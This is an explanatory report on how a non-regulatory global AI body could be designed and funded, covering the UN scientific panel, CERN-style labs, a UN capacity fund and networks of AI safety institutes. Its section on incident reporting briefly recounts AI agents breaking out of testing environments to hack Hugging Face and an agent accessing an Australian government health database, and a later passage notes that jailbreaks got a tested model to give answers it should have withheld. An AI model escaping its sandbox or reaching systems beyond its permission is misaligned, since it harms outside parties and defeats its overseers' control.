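# A Global AI Body That Funds Tools and Risk Modelling Instead of Regulating: Designs and Precedents

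## What a non-regulatory AI body is, and the choices in designing one

A non-regulatory AI body is an international organisation or partnership that provides knowledge, tools, money or voluntary standards for artificial intelligence but has no legal power over the governments and companies it serves. The United Nations already has one, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025. Its forty experts review research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. *AI explained* (Dickinson, 2026), an article for the UN's news service, describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory". The panel released a preliminary report in July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects its first comprehensive report in 2027.

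Regulatory authority is the legal power to set binding rules for states or firms, check compliance and impose consequences. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) comes close to having all of these powers. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards, under which inspectors account for nuclear material and visit sites. If a state refuses, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council. Julia Morse's chapter in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) gives the example of North Korea, which the agency's director general referred to the Council in February 1993 after it refused a special inspection. The UN panel has no comparable power over AI companies or ministries.

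A body without those powers can still do many kinds of work. It can carry out scientific assessments, which are structured expert reviews of existing research written for governments. It can fund research and build risk models, which are explicit calculations of how likely harmful events are and how much damage they would do. It can also make things for others to use, such as shared datasets, registers of AI accidents, or software for evaluations, the structured tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. It can write voluntary standards, which nobody has to follow unless a law or contract adopts them. It can also do capacity building, which means providing training, equipment and advice that enable a country to use or govern AI on its own. Much of this output is a global public good, something all countries can use without using it up and that nobody can easily withhold from any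 of them. A published test is an example, unlike time on a shared supercomputer, where hours used by one country are unavailable to others.

### Two ways of sorting the proposals

The widest survey of the field is the Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, a literature review by Matthijs Maas and José Villalobos. It sorts forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions into seven models, each with precedents from other fields. The last column of the table uses the definition of regulatory authority given above.

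| Model | What it does | Precedents | Does it need regulatory authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Establishes what experts agree on | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | No |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Gives states a forum and writes informal norms | G20; Codex Alimentarius Commission (food standards) | No |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Aligns national rules, sometimes certifies or monitors | World Trade Organization; UN Environment Programme | Only where it regulates directly or compels compliance |
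| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Bans, licenses, inspects, tracks materials | IAEA safeguards | Yes |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Warns of incidents and coordinates the response | Financial Stability Board | Not for warnings; yes for orders |
| International joint research | Pools money and scientists | CERN, the European physics laboratory | No, unless it forbids rival research |
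| Distribution of benefits and access | Brings a technology to those without it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | No |

Several of the models need no legal powers in their basic form but would need them with small additions. Joint research on the model of CERN needs none, but one proposal in the review, by Miotti, would give a single international facility a monopoly on the most advanced AI and impose a moratorium on everyone else. An early-warning office needs none either, but Bremmer and Suleyman's Geotechnology Stability Board, which the review puts under the same heading, might also censor uploads of highly dangerous models, which would require legal powers.

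*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) begins with eight functions that such institutions could perform. Its eleven authors came from universities and from companies including Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Four of the functions concern research and sharing its results: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), and distributing access to it. The other four concern rulemaking and enforcement: setting standards, helping countries implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing power, data and models.

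They combined these functions into four possible bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus, much as the IPCC does. A Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies modelled on Gavi, would buy or develop advanced systems for societies that the market serves badly. An AI Safety Project would pool researchers and computing for technical safety work. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help governments apply them, and perhaps monitor compliance. Only monitoring compliance needs regulatory authority. "Rulemaking" in this scheme is broader than regulation, because anyone can publish a standard and offer to help others follow it.

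Neither classification requires a founder to choose only one category. Ho and colleagues considered their Commission and Safety Project an obvious pair, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes several proposals that combine functions from the IAEA, the IPCC, CERN and others.

### Six choices and what each costs

Maas and Villalobos reviewed forty-nine proposals and complained that most are vague about the attributes the institution would need. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, listed what his own definition of a "CERN for AI" left open, including the project's goals, the countries involved, the incentives for companies to take part, and whether it would be a government agency or a non-profit. Most items on such lists fall under six choices: function, membership, legal form, source of money, access to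 companies' models and data, and the status of what the body publishes.

Function largely sets the price. Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, took the budgets of twenty international organisations and estimated what an AI body would cost each year by type of work:

- $5 million to $50 million for scientific consensus-building
- $50 million to $500 million for political coordination, and the same for enforcing standards
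- $100 million to $1 billion for managing systemic risks and crises
- $1 billion to $10 billion for joint research, and the same for sharing benefits

These bands are rough, and Curl calls the budgets imperfect proxies. He also gives reasons why AI work may cost more or less than its precedent. The IPCC relies on volunteers and reports every five to seven years. AI moves too fast for that schedule, so an AI panel would probably have to pay its experts. But research on AI risks often needs only enough computing to test and adjust existing models, which is far cheaper than training new ones.

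Choosing who can join involves a trade-off between reach and speed. A body open to everyone may take years to agree, and then only on the little that all members accept, while a small club risks fragmenting governance and provoking disputes over who was excluded. Membership also tends to go with a particular agenda. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, coded fifteen AI governance instruments and institutions, including the Chinese-proposed organisation of the title, and scored their breadth from 0 for a club to 1 for a body open to all states. The UN panel and its companion dialogue scored 1, while the international network of AI safety institutes, the government-backed technical bodies that test advanced AI and research its risks, scored 0.25. Bodies that screened members for shared values concentrated on rights and safety,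 while those open to all gave more room to development. Fifteen hand-picked cases are not enough to establish whether membership shapes the agenda or the agenda shapes membership, but founders should expect their choice of members to affect the programme.

Open membership also costs money. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) lists travel, local research and policy work among the things poorer countries need funded before they can participate meaningfully. A wide membership can also be controversial even when a body has no powers. The UN panel had no authority over AI, but when it was formed, the Trump administration objected to how its members were chosen. The administration's representative said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies", The Republic reported.

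The choice of legal form depends mostly on what the founders want the body to have and how long they can wait for it. States can give a treaty organisation a permanent secretariat and a claim on members' dues, but they may need years to negotiate the treaty. That is one reason they have turned to task forces, clubs and networks since the Cold War. Morse's chapter for Microsoft counts nearly 150 such informal bodies today, more than double the number at the Cold War's end. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) rejects a treaty as too slow for a European AI laboratory and favours a joint undertaking, a form of public-private partnership under EU law. It points out that EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, was running ten months after it was proposed. EuroHPC then struggled to hire, however, and the EU's auditors found that it had added only 21 people, for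 a total staff of 36.

A single resolution can create a UN organ, but the UN then controls its scope, resources and future. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) confines the UN's AI panel to non-military AI, gives it secretariat support "within existing resources", and leaves its continuation for a later review. A foundation or non-profit avoids these constraints but answers to its founders. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum supports independent research through an AI Safety Fund and runs a voluntary information-sharing scheme. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the companies whose products are at issue.

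Networks are the lightest form. The Loop's *Why the resurgence of power politics favours informal governance* credits informal bodies with flexibility, speed and confidentiality. They also lose institutional knowledge. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) considers a semi-permanent core team that would serve several hosts in turn for the AI summits that governments have held since 2023. It expects the team to provide only "modest institutional memory" and to require continuing funds and some negotiation.

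An AI body can draw on three kinds of funding. Assessed contributions, which states owe under an agreed formula, are steady but unpopular with the treasuries that pay them. Voluntary contributions are easier to get, but donors may stop giving or earmark the money for particular uses. Earned income, from selling publications or services, seldom covers all of a body's costs. In Curl's example, about 45 leading developers paying some $200,000 each for audits would bring in roughly $10 million a year. This would require member states to pass laws making the audits compulsory, so a non-regulatory body cannot count on that revenue.

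Another choice is how much access the body should have to companies' models and data. The UN panel synthesises existing research, and its founding resolution gives it no right to test a model or request a company's records. This keeps the panel cheap and open, but dependent on what others publish. Dickinson notes that many safety assessments come from the developers themselves. The two main ways for a body to examine a model itself are to query it through an API, an interface that returns answers without handing over the model, or to obtain its weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained system. Ho and colleagues think API access is enough for developing evaluations and for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Research into a model's internal workings needs the weights, though perhaps not those of the newest model. Either kind of access is a risk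 for the company, since someone could copy the weights, use the model's answers to imitate it, or learn how to build another. Companies will therefore want a say in who gets access.

The last choice is what official standing the publications have. Experts can sign a report alone, or governments can approve it line by line, as they do with the main IPCC documents. Approval makes it harder for a government to disown the findings later, but it takes time, and Morse warns that governments can put off action by saying they are waiting for a final consensus. The UN panel's annual summary is to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but not prescribe a response. *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks* relays a suggestion from the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford AI Governance Initiative that the UN build consensus slowly while another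 organisation does narrower scientific work quickly. A body that writes voluntary standards must also decide whether to write them so that legislators can cite them in laws, which requires more precise wording than a guide to good practice.

### One body, worked through

As an invented example with invented numbers, suppose some governments set up a risk-modelling body to estimate each year the damage that AI-assisted cyberattacks could do to electricity grids. Every country has a grid, so the founders open membership to all UN members. They ask the General Assembly for a resolution because a treaty would take too long. A small team costs $15 million a year, within Curl's range for assessment bodies, and voluntary contributions cover it. The staff work from published research and incident reports sent in by grid operators, and they publish everything, including the code.

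The simplest version of the calculation multiplies the number of serious attempts per year by the share that succeed and the average loss per success. With 50 attempts, a success rate of 1 per cent and an average loss of $200 million, expected damage is $100 million a year. The success rate is uncertain because it depends on what attackers' AI tools can do, and published research describes tools already in circulation. If tests on an unreleased model pointed to a rate of 3 per cent, the estimate would rise to $300 million, and grid operators would learn of it before the model went on sale. The founders therefore decide to seek access to unreleased models.

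That change affects both the body's membership and its legal form. No developer is likely to open an unreleased model to staff from every UN member state, some of them rivals of its own government, so the body must either have fewer members or divide them into tiers. Petropoulos and colleagues propose tiers for their laboratory, in which full members would get voting rights and access to the more sensitive models, while partial members would do lower-security work. A panel of part-time experts serving under a resolution is also poorly placed to sign confidentiality contracts, take responsibility for a leak, or pay salaries that compete with industry's. The founders therefore need a treaty organisation, a foundation or something like a joint undertaking.

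Secure computing and full-time testers raise the budget. Britain's AI safety institute had £100 million when Curl wrote, and its American counterpart had $10 million, so the sum depends heavily on ambition. The source of the money also matters more than before, because a developer that dislikes a finding can already withdraw access and should not be able to withdraw funding as well. The test details could help an attacker, so the body publishes only a summary and restricts access to the annex, which means outsiders can no longer check where the 3 per cent figure came from. The body's function also shifts from providing a common reference for every country towards warning a few.

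Founders who insist on open membership can instead leave the testing to national AI safety institutes and ask only for the resulting success rates. The body then does not need secure premises, but its risk model depends on numbers its staff cannot verify and on the institutes running comparable tests.

### Pressure without powers

Some bodies have no regulatory authority and still get governments to change their laws. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 started in 1989 to coordinate policy against money laundering, has no legal status. Officials from member countries review one another's rules and practice, and since 2010 the group has published "black" and "grey" lists of countries that fall short of its standards. The group itself imposes no penalties, but banks elsewhere charge clients from listed countries more and delay their transactions. Morse, in a chapter for Microsoft,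 judges this system extremely effective and reports that the group's recommendations have spread across 200 economies. Aviation has a similar arrangement. The United States and the European Union run audits based on the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization and may restrict flights from countries that do badly.

Both cases only just fit the definition of a non-regulatory body, because others decide on the punishment. They also depend on those others having a reason to punish. Morse cautions that reputation works when states share priorities and may fail when their interests diverge. An AI body that rated countries or developers publicly would need insurers, large customers or national regulators who cared enough to act on those ratings.

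An international body can influence governments through money as well as publicity. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund shape domestic policy through the conditions on their loans. These conditions are contractual rather than regulatory because they bind only governments that accept the money, although a government with nowhere else to borrow may have little choice. Some AI proposals include similar conditions. Ho and colleagues suggest that access to the Collaborative's technology could be a reward for countries that agree to regulate AI more strictly. Curl suggests that a body could suspend model evaluations, computing resources or emergency assistance for members that do not pay their dues.

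The definition no longer fits when members commit to punishing any failures the body reports. The Institute for Law & AI review describes a proposal by Trager and colleagues for an organisation that would do little more than certify whether a country's AI oversight meets international standards. Other countries would then put up trade barriers against those without a certificate. Denying a certificate would therefore have the effect of a ruling, even though the organisation itself would not fine anyone or shut anything down.

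## The case for a body that funds research and shares its results

Supporters of a body that funds research and shares the results argue that AI safety research gets too little money, because whoever pays for it has to share the benefit with everyone else. They also argue that most countries lack the computing power, data and trained people to use AI well, or to judge the systems that foreign companies sell them. Supporters who worry most about safety research tend to want a laboratory or a research programme, while those who worry more about countries' lack of resources tend to want a fund.

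### Why no state builds the tool alone

Ho and colleagues argue in a footnote that safety may be underfunded by default because it is a public good, and that their AI Safety Project would give states a way to contribute together.

Suppose, hypothetically, that it costs $50 million to build software that tests whether an AI model will help an attacker break into hospital computers. Having it would save each of twenty states $10 million by reducing attacks. A state that built it alone would spend $50 million to save $10 million, so none would build it alone. Yet the twenty together would save $200 million, four times the cost. If they split the bill equally, each would pay $2.5 million and come out $7.5 million ahead.

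Anyone can copy the software once it exists, so each state has a reason to let others pay for it. If nineteen states have already agreed to cover the cost at about $2.6 million each, the twentieth can wait and get its full $10 million benefit without paying. If enough states wait, nobody builds the software. A common body can help by collecting pledges and spending nothing until they reach $50 million, so that no state risks paying for half a tool. States would still be tempted to hold back, but the body does not need all twenty to contribute. Six could pay about $8.3 million each and still gain, even if the other fourteen used the software for free.

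The argument is weaker when some states gain much more than others. A state that expected to gain $60 million would build the software itself, and the rest could copy it without any international body. A single government will sometimes pay for this kind of work, as Britain has done by funding its own AI safety institute. But that government will build for its own needs, and a test designed around British hospitals may be of little use in Jakarta.

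A common body would also avoid duplicated work, which is a reason to create one even where money is plentiful. If three states each expected to gain $60 million from a project that costs $50 million, and each built its own version, they would spend $150 million on work that could be done once for $50 million. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN's expert High-level Advisory Body on AI, argues on these grounds that the global level is the most efficient place to pool scientific knowledge, because the alternative is "fragmented and duplicative efforts".

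### Goods that need one provider and goods that need everyone

In the example, one tool was enough for all twenty states. Some real goods, such as the recipe for a vaccine, work the same way. One laboratory can work out the recipe for the whole world, and a second laboratory doing the same adds little. Economists call this a best-shot good. Wiping out the disease is harder, because one country that stops vaccinating can reinfect its neighbours, and economists call eradication a weakest-link good.

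Safety tools resemble the recipe because once someone invents a method for spotting deceptive behaviour in a model, or writes a good set of evaluations, anyone can copy it. Funding from a few states is enough, which suits a body that cannot compel contributions. Getting developers to use the tools is more like eradication. The body cannot require them to run a test, and if the least careful developer never does, perhaps because it is racing a competitor, every country its models reach is still exposed.

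Datasets fall somewhere in between. One organisation can design the format, host the files and check their quality, but recordings of each language and medical records from each health system have to come from the places concerned. Each contribution adds value, so a dataset covering 150 countries is still valuable, although it may be of little use in the countries that stayed out.

Incident reporting comes closest to eradication. Suppose ten developers run similar systems and nine of them report their accidents. The register would hold nine-tenths of all accidents if every developer had the same number, but the developer with the worst record has the most reason to stay out. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes two cases in which the victim was an outside organisation, one of them a foreign government. In July 2026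 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. A register that took reports only from developers would depend on the party with the most to lose by making them. A non-regulatory body could also take reports from victims, who have less to hide.

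### A laboratory or a panel

The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues describe would be a research institution with its own engineers, large-scale computing and negotiated access to leading companies' models. Its staff would study how to measure dangerous abilities, train models that behave reliably, and secure and monitor models in use. Ho and colleagues model it on CERN and ITER, the international nuclear fusion project. Governments run both, but they think the Safety Project need not be intergovernmental, because so much of the expertise is in companies and civil society. They expect a few founders who take the risks seriously, such as the American and British governments and the AI companies, and want membership to widen later so that other countries recognise the findings.

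They also partly address the problem of states that wait for others to pay. The project would publish whatever mattered for safety, but members could own its commercially valuable inventions jointly or license them cheaply. If each paying member in the twenty-state example also received licences worth $3 million, a state that skipped its $2.5 million share would lose more than it saved.

People often call this kind of project a "CERN for AI", but the phrase also covers plans as different as Petropoulos and colleagues' European laboratory and Miotti's global monopoly. Like CERN, the Safety Project would pool money and scientists for research that everyone can read. It would not build its own frontier models.

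A second plan comes from Frazier (2024), who argues in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* that governments are writing rules for AI before they understand its risks. He proposes a cycle in which researchers identify risks and make recommendations, regulators act on them, and the new rules fund another round of research. His example is car safety in the United States. For decades, regulators worked from accident reports that often left out the cause. Insurers then realised that safer cars would mean fewer claims, and they developed crash tests through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, where fewer than ten engineers and scientists design and run the tests on new models. Regulators use the results when they update their standards, and the next generation of cars faces harder tests.

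The institute has no power to ban a car, so its example suggests that good tests can change an industry without coercion. But it had funders who saved money when cars became safer, and a national regulator ready to turn its findings into rules. An AI body would need equivalents of both.

Frazier wants the research to be international because he thinks that companies have little commercial reason to study risks and that national bodies are too small or too closely tied to national aims. He cites the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give American researchers shared computing and data. Its planners asked for $2.6 billion to serve about 19,000 users, all in the United States or attached to American organisations, and wrote of maintaining "American dominance" in AI. Frazier argues that researchers who depend on Congress for that money will feel pressure to show gains in competitiveness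 and may neglect risks.

Yet Frazier also thinks a CERN for AI is unlikely to work. CERN's founders were a small group of neighbouring European states with similar aims. They barred military work in its convention, and several later closed their own physics laboratories and sent the money and staff to CERN. Governments today regard AI as a source of military and economic advantage, and even allies limit their cooperation. Frazier notes that American law keeps Japanese nationals out of sensitive research that the US government sponsors. Governments also agree less about what an AI laboratory would do. Physicists could argue over the size of the next collider, but an AI laboratory's members might not agree on whether it should only test the models companies send it or also develop remedies.

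He therefore prefers a body more like the IPCC, in which experts meet at fixed intervals and write consensus reports. It would need fewer resources and suit a field whose researchers are scattered. Like Curl, he would pay the experts, because they have too many lucrative offers to volunteer for months, and have them report far more often than the IPCC does.

The UN's scientific panel now does some of what Frazier asked for in 2024, but it does no research of its own. The Safety Project is meant to fill that gap.

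Frazier's paper appeared in a Lawfare series funded by the Knight Foundation and Meta. The publisher states that neither had any editorial role, but Meta has a commercial interest in putting research before regulation. Frazier's case for international research does not depend on that order, since a government can pay for risk research and pass laws in the same year.

### Talent, computing power and models

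The most common objection is that companies already have nearly everything a research body would need, including the people. Ho and colleagues worry that their proposed project could do harm by hiring safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier AI. Safety work may go better close to development, where researchers can see how the systems are made, and a company that loses its safety staff may become less careful. They suggest dual appointments or advisory posts, and expect the project's international standing to attract people who would not otherwise work on safety. Dual appointments would keep expertise inside the companies, but researchers would be somewhat less independent because they would be studying their other employer's products.

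Computing power is also unevenly distributed. When Frazier wrote, Meta was planning to spend billions of dollars on computing power, while America's National Science Foundation had $140 million for six AI research projects, only some of which concerned risk. Pooling public money would narrow the gap but not close it. Supporters can cite Curl's point that much of the research needs only existing models. This is a good answer for evaluations, but a weaker one for research on how dangerous behaviour first appears during the training of very large models, because that research requires training such models.

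Companies may also refuse to share their models. To reduce the risk of copying, Ho and colleagues would restrict membership, divide sensitive information among separate teams, limit what each researcher can do with a model, and review results internally before release. These precautions might satisfy companies, but each makes the research less of a public good. A closed group that kept its results to itself would mainly benefit its own members. Ho and colleagues leave open whether a Safety Project would be the most effective way to make technical progress.

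Access by agreement also lets the company decide what to share. Frazier points out that OpenAI alone chose what to disclose about GPT-4 when it released the model. A developer has some reason to cooperate, since it would receive tests and safeguards that others had helped pay for, but it would have less reason after the body's first damaging finding about it.

The remaining objection is that research meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable. Researchers concerned with safety did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method also became a standard step in turning raw language models into commercial products. A body that published everything would give such methods to every developer, including careless ones. Even a published evaluation can help people who want to misuse a model, because they can learn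 from it which dangerous abilities the model has.

The plan to publish safety findings while licensing other inventions helps a little, but a method like this one falls into both categories. A body could instead favour work that adds little to capabilities, such as incident registers, security and tests of existing models, and withhold details that would help an attacker. Supporters might add that companies would soon discover the same methods anyway, but relying on that argument weakens their case for the body's own research.

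### The access argument

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the declaration from the first AI safety summit. Seven countries were party to all of them, and 118, mostly in the global South, were party to none. The advisory body also found that none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country. It called this measure a proxy because many of those machines lack the chips that AI developers prefer.

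A country in this position has trouble both using AI and judging it. Its health ministry may have no one who can check whether a diagnostic system trained on European patients works on its own patients. Ho and colleagues give several reasons why markets may not solve the problem. Private developers may not build for the country's languages and conditions, may charge more than it can afford, and may limit access to their models in ways that prevent local researchers from adapting them.

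The Advisory Body made three proposals to help. A capacity development network would link UN-affiliated training centres, and the centres would provide teachers, computing time and data to officials, researchers and social entrepreneurs. A global fund would pay for shared computing, testing tools, datasets and a library of models for countries that could not otherwise obtain them. A global AI data framework would set common definitions and standards for where training data comes from and how people may use it, and would supply template agreements for sharing data across borders. It would not create new legal rights over data.

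The network, the fund and the framework were meant to work together. Suppose the health ministry wants to adapt an open model to read chest X-rays from its own clinics. A centre in the network could lend it an engineer and some computing time, the fund could pay the bill, and the framework could provide a ready-made contract for using X-rays from a neighbouring country.

The Advisory Body thought it unrealistic to offer poor countries computing power that even the richest companies and governments struggle to get, and it described the fund's aim as putting "a floor under the AI divide". Some of what the fund would buy, such as datasets and safety solutions with "global applicability", would be open to everyone, and people concerned mainly with safety would support those purchases too. Computing time and training places are a form of aid. The Advisory Body tells donors that joint work builds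 habits of cooperation and encourages countries to adopt common templates for governing data and models.

The access argument also faces a serious objection. Ho and colleagues observe that the obstacles keeping poor countries from benefiting go well beyond access, and include schooling, infrastructure and a lack of local firms to use the technology. They doubt that a body distributing AI would necessarily do more good than other development spending. The Advisory Body's answer is to pay for skills and data as well as machines. That makes the programme more likely to work, but also slower, more expensive and harder to distinguish from ordinary development aid.

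### Why supporters want it to have no powers

Many supporters see the lack of regulatory authority as an advantage because it makes it easier for rival states to join. Under a regulator, each state would have to accept limits and trust the others to do the same, and no government wants to go first. A research body doesn't require this, and a state that gives its rival a better safety test loses little if the rival's models become safer. Frazier argues that failure to agree on a global regulator need not prevent an international research organisation, and he points to the IPCC, which governments created because they all wanted an authoritative account of the science. In autumn 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation reported that the United States and China had reached a narrow agreement on AI incidents while taking opposite positions on global governance at the UN.

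Supporters also stress that no state gives up sovereignty, since a government can ignore a report without breaking any law. Governments can still be wary of such a body. Frazier recounts that American officials did not want an organisation made up mainly of scientists to judge climate science, which is one reason the IPCC gives governments a role in its reports. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

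Some supporters do hope for that drift. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wrote that if risks became more acute, AI might require "harder functions" such as monitoring, verification and enforcement. A government that opposes global regulation can therefore reasonably suspect that a research body is the first step towards it. Founders who want such governments to join could write the body's limits into its founding document, as CERN's members did when they ruled out military work.

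Such a body could also be set up quickly. *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024) proposes that one or more philanthropists fund an institution immediately, without waiting for governments, and offer it to the UN within three years. It would bring 50 to 60 experts together in one place, at a total cost in the tens of millions of dollars. They would help legislators anywhere in the world draft AI laws, coordinate the many groups writing standards, and support research on public problems such as health and energy.

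Harris and Deb cite as a precedent Ted Turner's gift of $1 billion to UN causes in 1997, when the United States was withholding more than $1 billion in dues. Turner set up the United Nations Foundation to channel the money, and it later raised hundreds of millions more from other donors. They also estimate that private American foundations gave more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy, so donors could afford their request. Deb works for one such donor, the Omidyar Network.

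The budget would cover little beyond the experts themselves. If "tens of millions" means $30 million, it comes to about $180,000 a year for each of 55 experts, to cover pay, travel and meetings. Yet Harris and Deb also want the institution to build a global version of the National AI Research Resource, partly by requiring companies to reserve computing capacity for vetted researchers. A philanthropic body could not impose that requirement, and the American version alone was to cost $2.6 billion.

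Frazier hopes research from a similar kind of organisation will hold off premature rules, whereas Harris and Deb hope their experts will speed rules up. Their institution would, among other tasks, draft a worldwide licensing and registration standard for AI systems that governments could make binding. Harris and Deb concede that philanthropic money is "never apolitical" and that the body would eventually need a democratic mandate, which is why they call it interim. Philanthropic funding may allow staff to start work within months, but governments may not want the institution when the three years are over.

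### The UN fund in 2025 and 2026

In September 2024, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology. They did not create the Advisory Body's proposed global fund, but asked the secretary-general, António Guterres, to take the idea into account when suggesting voluntary ways to pay for AI capacity building. He replied in July 2025 with *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025), which proposed a fund with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion.

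The money would go mainly to countries at the lowest of five levels of AI development, where connections are unreliable, structured data is scarce and experts in government and business are few. Over two to four years, the fund would help a group of them reach the next level, with a national strategy, basic computing in universities or ministries, and a few pilot projects. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. A steering committee of donors, UN agencies and representatives of the recipients would run the fund, and independent technical panels would assess the projects. The fund would close once it had met its goals.

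Guterres also said existing money would not be enough, because many recent announcements did not identify where the funds would come from and many covered only one country or region. The Global AI Summit on Africa had resolved to set up a $60 billion fund, but even if the money reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing.

Governments and foundations would provide most of the voluntary contributions. One suggestion was that large technology platforms donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion a year would require $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate, or $10 trillion at the lower. The precedent was a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for Unitaid, a global health agency, since 2006. That is roughly $130 million a year, far below what the AI fund would need.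 Platforms could also stop donating at any time.

Guterres was still asking for the money in February 2026, when he set a target of $3 billion, the top of the earlier range, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. He called it "a small price for AI diffusion that benefits all" (UN Geneva, 2026). Governments had asked only for the July 2025 report, and the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, the page that tracks this part of the compact, marks its delivery as the completed milestone. In July 2026 the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, was still calling for AI commitments "backed by financing & measurable progress" (*First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026).

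Regional funding moved sooner than the proposed global fund. In October 2026, the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme began implementing their own AI financing initiative, starting with five countries, according to *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026). The initiative is separate from the global fund and does not help the vulnerable states outside Africa that Guterres had worried about.

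The Advisory Body recommended the fund and the scientific panel in the same report, and the General Assembly created the panel within a year. Neither would have power over governments or companies, but the panel could start with the UN's existing resources, while the fund needs at least $1 billion in voluntary contributions.

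## The case for networks of existing institutions instead of a new organisation

In 2024, governments decided against a central UN fund for AI and called for partnerships and more use of existing bodies. Some researchers would organise most international AI work this way. They think a new organisation would spend years negotiating its founding documents and hiring staff, then repeat work that others already do. National AI safety institutes already have staff, budgets and, in some cases, access to companies' models. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which does policy research for 38 mostly wealthy states, has had AI principles since 2019.

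Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) make the fullest version of this argument in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a Brookings Institution paper. They think it is too early to centralise AI governance, because nobody yet knows everything the models can do or how people will use them. An institution designed around this year's risks might not suit next year's. They would rather expand the "network of networks" made up of international organisations, groups of governments, standards bodies, companies and researchers.

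### How work passes through a network

Their main example begins in 2016, when Japan proposed that the G7, a club of large rich democracies, study AI. The G7 gave the task to the OECD, which produced the 2019 principles. Forty-four countries adopted them, and the G20 drew on them for its own declaration. Japan used its next G7 presidency, in 2023, to start the Hiroshima Process, which produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that same year. Another 49 governments later joined a group supporting the code, and the OECD built a system for companies to report how they follow it.

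A few governments that broadly agreed could start quickly, an organisation with staff did the detailed work, and other governments joined once the arrangement was in place. Kerry and colleagues add that when several groups work at once, the failure of one does not stop the rest. They accept that some efforts will duplicate others, but regard these as experiments, some of which will succeed.

Proponents of a network of existing institutions compare it to the internet, which has no central governing body and depends on a loose collection of technical and non-profit groups. They also cite Metcalfe's Law, under which a network's value is proportional to the square of the number of points it connects. But each connection takes work, and the number of possible pairs rises from 45 for ten institutes to 18,528 for the UN's 193 members. A central body would need only 193 links, one to each state.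 Real networks avoid most of this work by relying on hubs such as the OECD, so the practical disagreement is about whether to have one hub or several.

Several hubs can duplicate much of each other's work. Kerry and colleagues cite a study that had identified 200 sets of AI ethics principles and guidelines by 2023. They find it encouraging that such documents tend to agree, but the agreement also suggests that many people spent time writing much the same thing. Small countries, unlike large companies, cannot afford to send someone to every forum. Brookings receives donations from Meta and Microsoft, and says that donations do not influence its findings.

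### The network of AI safety institutes

The closest thing to a networked, non-regulatory AI body is the group of AI safety institutes that governments proposed in Seoul in May 2024 and launched that November. Araujo, Fort and Guest note in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) that the British, American and Japanese institutes have no regulatory powers.

Some existing institutions already have the access to models and the funding that a new organisation would have to negotiate. In November 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* reports that testers using jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, obtained answers the model should have withheld. The British institute still tests the most powerful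 models before release. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That increase is larger than the £100 million the institute had in 2024.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU's representative, the AI Office, is unusual because it is also a regulator, with powers over the whole European market. The group was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when its members changed the name and Britain became its coordinator. The British government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed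 the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name leaves out "safety" and describes the narrower job of improving how people test AI.

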